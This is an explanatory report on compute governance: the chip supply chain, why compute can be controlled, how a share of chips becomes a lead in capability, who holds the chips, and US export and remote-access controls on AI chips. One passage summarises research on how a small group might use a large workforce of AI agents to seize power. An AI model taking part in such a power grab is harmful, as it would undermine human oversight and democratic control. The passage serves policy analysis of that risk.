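# Compute governance and export controls as levers on which actors control advanced AI

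## What are the instruments, and why can computing power be controlled?

Compute governance uses rules on chips, data centres and training runs to pursue AI policy goals. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to some countries. Several governments attach legal duties to very large training runs, and researchers have proposed chips that would report or limit their own use. Because the most capable AI systems tend to need the most compute, these measures can affect both safety and which governments and companies can build those systems.

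### Compute, training and inference

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. In training, computers run the network over huge quantities of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Inference means running the finished model to compute an output from an input, such as a user's question. A training run takes far more computation than a single answer, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that inference uses most of the world's AI compute, because popular models answer millions of people.

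The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, operations per second, and a simple product connects the two:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of running × share of peak speed achieved

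For example, a cluster of chips that sustains 10²⁰ operations a second takes 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Developers buy so much computing power because using more of it has reliably improved their models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regularities in how a model's error falls as its inputs grow. If L is the model's average error at its training task (predicting the next word, say) and C is the training compute, L falls roughly in proportion to C^(−α), where α is a small positive constant. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the error by about the same fraction. The laws are much less reliable for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill.

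The compute used for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, according to Sastry and colleagues, or doubled about every six months. The amount of computation a dollar of chips buys doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from spending more on chips. By 2025 a leading AI supercomputer had over 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

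### The supply chain

Very few companies can make these chips. The supply chain begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Chipmakers name each generation of chip technology in nanometres, and a smaller number means a more advanced process. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market-research firm, explains that chipmakers can still reach 7 nanometres with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Below that, DUV needs so many exposures that costs rise and too many chips come out faulty, so manufacturers turn to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies EUV machines for volume production. Its newest machines cost up to $400 million each, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026).

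Euronext (2026) reported in July that China can currently neither make nor obtain EUV machines. China has begun producing its own advanced DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly twenty for 2027, while ASML makes 130 a year. China also has an EUV prototype, but the prototype has not yet produced a chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

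Most companies that design AI chips own no factories and pay a contract manufacturer to make them, usually the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share of the contract market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung of South Korea at 6% and SMIC, the largest Chinese manufacturer, at 5%. TrendForce, which counts slightly differently, had TSMC at 72.5% a quarter earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Both figures cover all contract chipmaking, much of it unrelated to AI, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. In 2020, TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for processes of 10 nanometres and below.

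An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor and feeds it data quickly. Three companies share that market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50%, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier. A shortage of this memory can limit a country's AI chip industry. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, expects memory to be the main constraint on the AI chips of Huawei, the Chinese technology company, until about 2028.

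The US company Nvidia dominates chip design. Sastry and colleagues put its share of data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that most AI developers use) at over 90%. That figure dates from early 2024 or before and excludes other types of chip. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Epoch AI estimates that largely because of TPUs, Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. Amazon also designs its own chips, AMD sells a rival line of GPUs, and Huawei leads in China. Chip design is concentrated, but it is far from a monopoly like ASML's.

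The finished chips go into data centres. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) rent the chips they use, often from these five companies.

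The critical steps in making advanced chips take place in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so a handful of governments, if they agree, can decide which other countries get the chips.

### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than any other input to AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because so few firms supply it. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and not all of them endorsed every claim. Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors acknowledge in a summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, that readers may suspect a bias towards AI developers, and they call the suspicion "healthy".

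The computing clusters that train frontier models are hard to hide because they are so large. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which was large for 2023, needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its buildings are visible from space. Epoch AI tracks such sites using only public material: satellite images, permits, company announcements and news. By September 2026, its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* even estimates the size of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

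The database is impressive work for outsiders, though it omits more than half of the world's AI compute. A government with inspectors and spy satellites could presumably do better. But a photograph of a building shows little about what the computers inside are doing. To learn whether they are training a dangerous model or recommending videos, a regulator needs the operator's cooperation or some technical means of checking.

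Chips are excludable, meaning that someone can keep others from using them. A developer who wants to use a chip must either possess it or rent time on it, and whoever possesses it can cut off a user, by unplugging it if necessary. Chips are also rivalrous, which means that while one customer's job occupies a chip, nobody else can use that processing power. Published information is harder to control. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, because anyone who had the method could copy it and share it at almost no cost.

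People can quantify compute by counting chips and measuring their speed, memory and connections, which is easy for the firm that owns the chips and considerably harder for anyone else. Analysts often convert different chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* acknowledges that this method is limited because speed on paper differs from speed in use and chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell. Most of its estimates have a 90% interval whose upper bound is about twice its lower bound.

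Supply chain concentration strengthens the other three properties. A regulator has few companies to watch, and a buyer those companies turn away has no other supplier. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, since EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Sastry and colleagues rate the other ingredients of AI on the same four properties, along with the trained model that comes out at the end:

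| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the contrast between the chips and the model they produce is important. A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell only the outputs, so the model's excludability is rated "medium". But the weights are a computer file, and once the developer publishes them or a thief takes them, copies can spread to anyone. Running one copy may take only a few dozen chips. The main argument for intervening during training is that once a model is in circulation, the authorities may be unable to find all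 the machines that run it.

The four properties describe the industry today, and they can weaken. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given capability requires. Some powerful systems never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Heim and colleagues reply that only a few actors will have the best models for as long as larger training runs produce better ones. If they are right, compute controls can keep limiting who has the most advanced models, even as they gradually lose their effect on who has less advanced ones.

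### Three uses of compute in governance

Sastry and colleagues sort what policymakers can do with this hold into visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is developing and deploying which AI systems. A government can require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute, or require developers to report large training runs. An international registry could track the ownership of each advanced chip. But the reports would be worth stealing, because a rival firm or a foreign intelligence service could learn from them how advanced the leading AI systems are.

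The paper uses "allocation" to mean changing who has compute and what they do with it. Governments already do this when they build public supercomputers for academics, subsidise domestic chip factories, or deny chips to a rival state. The more ambitious proposals include a jointly owned international laboratory modelled on CERN (the European particle-physics centre) and a "compute reserve" that would buy up new chips and release them at a pace its managers judged safe.

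Enforcement is the power to stop or punish violations. If a developer skips a mandatory safety test, a regulator can order the developer's cloud provider to cut off its access to computing power, which works faster than a lawsuit. Some proposals would build enforcement into the chips.

A single measure can serve more than one of these purposes. A rule that lets a government see a training run may also let it forbid the run, and the authors warn that such powers could "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes" as well as protect the public.

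### Export controls, compute thresholds and hardware-enabled mechanisms

An export control forbids sending listed goods or technology to certain places or users without a government licence. In October 2022 the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI and much of the equipment for making them, and it has revised the rules repeatedly since. The stated aim was to slow China's technological and especially military progress. Export controls mainly affect who gets the technology, and their effectiveness depends on how concentrated the supply chain is. A ban on Nvidia's chips achieves little if the buyer can get equally good ones from another supplier. The controls also apply to the physical chip, so they may not cover a customer who rents chips that stay in another country.

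A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The duties might be to notify the government, to run safety tests or to share the results. Legislators like thresholds because a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute.

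A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware (its built-in low-level software) that reports, verifies or limits how or where the chip is used. One proposal would have each chip hold a digital licence that a regulator periodically renews, and the chip would slow down or stop without a valid one. Another would limit fast connections between chips, so that a buyer could run small jobs but could not assemble a cluster large enough for frontier training. Sastry and colleagues called such enforcement "highly speculative" in 2024. They also worried that hackers or an abusive government could use a remote off-switch against the chips' owners.

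### Selective restrictions and general limits

These instruments can affect the distribution of AI differently depending on whom they bind. A selective restriction, such as an export ban on one country, binds only some actors, while a general limit, such as an agreed worldwide cap on training runs, would bind every developer.

Suppose one developer has 100 units of compute and a foreign rival has 50. An export ban that halves the rival's supply increases the leader's advantage from two to one to four to one, and the leader can still train the same systems as before. A worldwide cap of 40 units per developer eliminates that advantage and makes the most advanced training run smaller. Someone who fears the technology itself therefore has reason to prefer the cap, while someone who mainly fears the rival will find the ban more attractive.

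Policies do not always fit neatly into those that restrict particular actors and those that restrict everyone. A compute threshold applies equally to all large developers in the country that enacts it, but not to their competitors abroad. A licence built into the chip could enforce either a ban on one country or a cap on everyone, depending on who issues the licences and on what terms. Even a limit that names nobody affects some actors more than others. Sastry and colleagues consider a quota on the number of AI chips that the world's factories may produce each year, and expect it to raise prices and most hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute.

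## How does a share of the chips become a share of AI capability, and who holds the chips?

In the example above, an export ban widened the leading developer's lead over its rival from twice the compute to four times. The effect on the balance of AI capability depends on what developers can do with extra chips and on who gets the chips that the ban frees.

### What developers do with chips

Extra chips allow bigger training runs, whose results the scaling laws describe, and more experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than final training runs, and that other developers show the same pattern. Developers use experiments to learn which data, designs and training methods to use in the final run. A company short of chips could still pool them for one large run, but it would have tried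 fewer ideas first. With a million H100-equivalents, a developer could carry out dozens of runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

Developers also need chips to serve customers, whose payments help fund more chips. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and half for inference, which served around a billion users. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The company then agreed to rent one data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. A developer with an equally good model but too few chips to serve it would miss out on that income and the chips it could buy.

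The last use could become the most important. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, uses processing power while it works, so a developer's stock of chips limits how many agents it can run at once. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which examines how a small group might use a workforce of AI agents to seize power, estimates how large that workforce could become.

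One estimate starts from an Epoch AI forecast that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2030. If each performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak and runs at 40% of that speed in practice, the total is roughly 10²³ operations per second. Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If an AI system does as much with each operation as a brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times the 1,800 or so that the average American works. One AI project would then control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. For comparison, about 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide.

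The highest figure is ten thousand times the lowest, entirely because of uncertainty about how much computation a brain performs. Davidson and colleagues find the upper end more plausible, partly because they expect AI to help make itself more efficient. Their most important assumption is that future AI systems will match top human experts operation for operation. They also acknowledge that a company might prefer fewer, more powerful systems to billions of human-like ones.

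Each actor's share of the chips may matter more for the distribution of power than the total number of chips. If two actors have the same model and one has a fifth of the other's chips, it can run a fifth as many copies. In training, by contrast, a fivefold difference in compute makes only a modest difference to a model's error. So the more work a country or company gives to AI agents, the more directly its chips determine how much it can get done.

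Counting operations per second may understate the advantage of the newest chips, because running agents also takes a lot of memory and fast connections between chips. Epoch AI has built an index that accounts for both. Its *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in operations per second grew 2.6-fold. A Russian-language report on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that one of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips has eight times the agent-running capacity of the older H200, a much larger gap than the one between their rated speeds. The index is calculated from chip specifications, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

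### The access effect and the performance effect

AI capability depends on chips and on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much performance a developer gets from a given number of operations. Developers keep improving this efficiency.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine this with the price of hardware in a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars. The hardware available that year turns the money into a budget of *b* = f_h(*i*) operations, and the algorithms of the day turn the operations into performance *p* = f_a(*b*). Put together:

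p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys better performance.

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms halved the operations needed for that score every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The computation a dollar of chips buys also doubled roughly every two years, so the cost of a fixed result fell by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If both rates held for a $100 million training run, the same result would cost a little over $2 million three years later. A developer spending $100 million at that point would get what would have cost $4.5 billion three years earlier.

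These efficiency rates are old and come from image recognition, so they may not hold for today's language models. Pilz and colleagues give only one language example, but its rate is similar. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

Pilz and colleagues consider three kinds of developer: a large investor at the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to train a model with a given new capability. The company gets there later and the individual later still, and by then the large investor has much more capable models. If Pilz and colleagues are right, the biggest spenders will usually be first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, and everyone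 else will have them after a delay.

This pattern can fail where performance has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader has almost nothing left to gain while others catch up. The same may be happening on some language model tests. xAI's Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters (another word for weights) as OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, but the smaller model does about as well on several benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Careful selection of training data made that possible. The result is either a strong example of the access effect or a sign that those benchmarks no longer separate good models from better ones.

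A leader can also stay dominant after its technical advantage shrinks. Customers who have built their work around its products may not want to switch, and in direct competition, such as financial trading, a slight edge can win most of the profit.

Pilz and colleagues at first assume that every developer benefits equally from new methods and keeps spending the same amount, but they admit that neither is true. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, about twenty times as much as GPT-3. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about that of GPT-4 in 2023, so GPT-4's improvements spread more slowly. Google and others design their own chips and probably pay less to use them than outside customers do. All of this favours the leaders, but a developer who could never train a frontier model can rent the use of one, or download one if its maker publishes the weights.

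### How far behind is an actor with fewer chips?

Pilz and colleagues' curves are conceptual, and nobody could read off them whether a follower will be two months behind or ten years. A rough formula can supply the number. Multiply an actor's chips by its algorithmic efficiency and call the product its effective compute. Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor G each year and that a follower always has a constant fraction f of it. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown by a factor of 1/f, so f × G^lag = 1, and therefore

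lag in years = ln(1/f) / ln(G)

If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows by a factor of G = 15 a year. A follower with a fifth of the leader's effective compute is then ln(5) / ln(15) = 1.61 / 2.71 = 0.59 years behind, or about seven months.

Both growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI reports that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, but data on closed models have been thin since early 2025. The threefold rate for algorithms is an assumption, somewhat faster than the old rate for image recognition. With more cautious rates of fourfold for compute and 2.5-fold for algorithms, G is 10 and the lag is a little over eight months.

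Because the formula contains a logarithm, large differences in chips become fairly small differences in time. At G = 15, halving the follower's effective compute adds about three months to its lag, whatever fraction of the leader's compute it had before. To keep a rival two years behind, the leader would need 225 times as much effective compute. The same advantage would produce a longer lag if progress were slower. If G fell to 3, the follower with a fifth of the leader's effective compute would be almost a year and a half behind.

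An estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, provides a partial check on the formula. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the institute calculated that a sixteenfold US advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, close to the 12 months that the formula gives with G = 15. But the institute thinks Chinese developers recover about half of that lead by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), which would put them closer to the US than their chips alone suggest.

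The leader's advantage matters even though the lag is only seven months. The leader has five times the follower's effective compute today and will still have five times as much in seven months. If AI systems come to do much of AI research, G could rise sharply, and the lag would shrink to a few months or weeks while the leader kept its fivefold advantage. The formula does not measure how much harm or good can happen in those weeks.

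The assumption that f stays constant is also doing a lot of work. Let the follower grow by a factor g a year instead. The lag then lengthens each year by

1 − ln(g) / ln(G)

years. Suppose the follower's algorithms improve threefold like the leader's but its chips only triple each year instead of growing fivefold. Then g = 9, and the lag lengthens by a little over two months each year, from seven months to about fourteen after three years. A follower that started with the same fifth and managed g = 20 would draw level in about five and a half years. So a control that slows the growth of a rival's chip supply year after year can eventually matter far more than a larger one-off loss of chips.

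### Where do the refused chips go?

An export ban can also change the leader's growth, which we have so far treated as fixed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the output of AI chips in 2025 was limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and by advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit. Epoch AI also finds that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. By May 2026, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year. In a market like this, the factories can sell everything they make, so a chip refused to one buyer goes to another.

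Suppose the factories produce 10 million H100-equivalents a year and sell 7 million in the United States, 2 million in China and 1 million elsewhere. The US government then halves sales to China. If the other buyers take the spare million in proportion to what they already buy, the total stays at 10 million, with about 7.9 million going to the United States, 1 million to China and about 1.1 million to the rest of the world.

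If these proportions last long enough to shape the stock of chips in use, and everyone's effective compute grows by a factor of 15 a year, the lag formula implies that China reaches any given level of AI about three months later than it would have without the ban. The United States reaches it about two weeks sooner. The American lead therefore grows from under six months to about nine, and the world's most advanced AI arrives slightly earlier.

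This is why an export ban on its own may reallocate chips more than it slows AI development. US policy already accounts for this trade-off. Under the recent licensing policy for Nvidia's H200, exporters must show that their sales to China will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The condition would be unnecessary if factories could make more chips for everyone.

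The actual acceleration could be more or less than two weeks, depending on who gets the spare chips. Much of the world's AI compute runs advertising and recommendation systems, or serves companies well behind the frontier. The leading developers would gain little if the chips went to such uses, and considerably more if they outbid everyone else for the whole million.

If the remaining buyers did not want the spare chips or lacked the electricity to run them, prices would drop, manufacturers would cut production, and total supply would fall. That is hard to imagine in today's shortage, but it could happen quite suddenly. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion and already absorbs most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction. Epoch AI sees no guarantee that this spending will keep growing rapidly after 2026.

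The argument also weakens over longer periods. Manufacturers build factories to meet expected sales, so they might build fewer if they permanently lost a large market. A ban on chipmaking equipment can reduce the world's chip supply more directly, by preventing factories in the target country from opening. Even then, someone else may buy the machines, just as memory that Huawei cannot get may end up in Nvidia's chips. A country that loses its foreign supplier also has a strong reason to build up its own industry, which would add to the world's supply over the years.

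### Who holds the chips?

A country's share of AI chips depends on whether you count the chips located there, the chips its companies own, or the chips its developers use.

The newest figures by location are in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and data on domestic production. Since 2022, the United States has received 72% of the world's new AI compute and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing, from 60% to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that breaks down the same data by year. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker chips. An earlier Epoch AI dataset, which counted GPU clusters, put China's share at 15% and the American share at about three-quarters in May 2025.

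Location matters because a state has legal authority over what is on its territory. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins start from the idea that a government can use the compute it hosts to govern AI, and they find that this option is very unevenly spread around the world. In later work at Oxford, they counted 132 hubs where cloud companies offer AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the hubs are in 33 countries, nine of which have chips suited only to inference. Brazil is the only host in South America, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* puts the number of host countries at 32 and reports that more than 150 nations have virtually no access to the compute needed to train modern models.

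The number of hubs is a poor guide to the amount of compute because hubs vary in size. The European Union has 27 hubs and the United States has 26, yet Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will own only about 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031. Hosting a hub also doesn't mean controlling it. American companies operate 87 hubs worldwide, so at least 61 of them must be in other countries. The host government can regulate the facility, but the company that runs it is also subject to the US government's authority.

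A few American companies own most AI chip capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the five hyperscalers together owned 71% at the end of 2025, and Google alone owned about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, or about a million H100-equivalents, which is less than any one of the top American hyperscalers owned. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Measured by electricity use, China's share in the same data is about 11%, according to Europe 2031, presumably because its chips do less work per watt.

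Outsiders don't know how much rented compute to add to China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like a requirement that cloud companies identify their customers.

Because most frontier developers rent their chips, and Google and Meta divide theirs between AI laboratories and other business, ownership figures do not show how much each developer can use. Epoch AI estimates what five leading developers were using in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

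| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The intervals overlap so much that OpenAI's first place is uncertain. But OpenAI alone probably used more compute than all Chinese companies owned, not counting chips they smuggled or rented. The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running at the time. If new chips took longer to install than Epoch assumed, the share could be about half.

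That share is likely to grow. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI considers a deliberately simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. From then on, their growth would depend on factories producing more chips rather than on taking a larger share. To sustain the quadrupling, the world's spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If their compute only tripled each year and algorithms still improved threefold, G would fall from 12 to 9, and a rival with a fifth of their effective compute would be nearly nine months behind instead of just under eight.

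## How do US export controls decide which countries and firms get chips?

US export controls work through licences, rather than a single cut to one country's supply like the ban in the earlier example. Whether a buyer needs a licence, and how likely it is to get one, depends on the chip, the country where it will be installed and the country where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. Since November 2026, it can also depend on who rents the chip afterwards.

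### How the licensing system works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls on chips. Its control list classifies advanced AI chips as 3A090 and the servers that contain them as 4A090. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. TPP does not include memory, so the H200 has the same TPP as the H100 even though it has more memory.

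BIS also sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China and treats Macau like a member of the group. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary of the current controls, officials presume denial for most applications to send advanced chips to these places, meaning they refuse unless the applicant gives them a good reason not to. For two other groups, D:1 and D:4, they presume approval. Where neither presumption applies, they decide case by case.

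A Chinese company cannot avoid the controls by opening an office abroad. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement covers subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

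BIS can also restrict exports to a specific company by putting it on the Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities* describes one batch of additions for which BIS required a licence for every item under its regulations and presumed it would deny applications, with a few exceptions such as food. The list traditionally covers only the companies it names. BIS extended it to their affiliates in 2025 but suspended the change less than two months later, during trade negotiations with China (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, 2026).

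Many advanced AI chips never pass through the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to certain foreign-made goods because their makers used US technology. A foundry (a contract chip manufacturer) outside the United States may need a license from BIS to deliver chips to a Chinese customer.

### From a ban on China to country tiers

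The October 2022 controls mainly targeted China and Macau. They restricted chips based partly on how fast the chips could exchange data with one another. A manufacturer could stay under that limit by slowing a chip's connections without reducing its computing power.

In October 2023, BIS replaced connection speed in its chip controls with performance density, which is computing power relative to the chip's area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), because Chinese organisations had been getting chips through third countries. The additions included Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Brazil, Malaysia and Singapore could still buy freely.

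The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere and divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies could have bought chips without limit. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau would have faced a presumption of denial. Every other country would have received a default quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance). According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a government could have increased that quota by up to 100% by making security commitments to the United States.

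The quota of 790 million was equivalent to just under 50,000 H100s, at 15,832 each. At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The quota would therefore have been generous for a national research project but tight for a country that wanted to become a major data-centre hub. The favoured allies included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, which left Poland and Portugal in the same tier as Brazil and Malaysia.

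American cloud companies would have faced much looser limits. A company with approved status could have built data centres in most of the world without further licences. It would have had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and the favoured countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). American companies would also have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, so the 7% limit would have let it install 350,000 in Brazil, seven times the country's default quota.

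Industry and several US partners protested. In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so its quotas never applied to anyone.

The administration then loosened the controls on China itself. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) names the H200 and AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of 20,919 is just under the limit. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, is well over it. An exporter must show that the sale will not reduce supply to American customers and that the buyer has adequate security procedures, and must have an independent laboratory in the United States test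 the chips.

Permission to sell has not guaranteed sales. By late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, as Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard that December.

### The limit on renting chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could apparently rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of AI chips as operators there built data centres to serve Chinese customers. Renting was less risky than smuggling because it seemed to be legal.

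The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against this practice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026. It took effect when the Federal Register published it three days later. It is an "interim final rule", which binds companies before the public has commented on it. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives, or will give, companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. BIS reviews these applications case by case. With H100s, the limit works out as

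12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

or 95 servers with eight chips each. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or 223 of the newer B300s would also exceed it. OpenAI's estimated computing power at the end of 2025 was about 2,300 times the limit.

A company that rented 757 H100s and ran them at 40% of peak speed would perform about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations, roughly the size of GPT-4's, would take more than six months, and one of 10²⁶ would take more than five years. This is a real barrier to frontier training, but if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the same chips will do next year what would take about 2,270 H100s today.

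The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot avoid the limit by splitting one large rental among its connected buildings. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. Those chips would be awkward to use for a large training run, in which chips must constantly exchange results, but they could work well for running copies of a finished model, since each copy needs few chips. The rule probably does more to keep Chinese developers from training frontier models abroad than to keep them from running large numbers of AI agents on rented chips.

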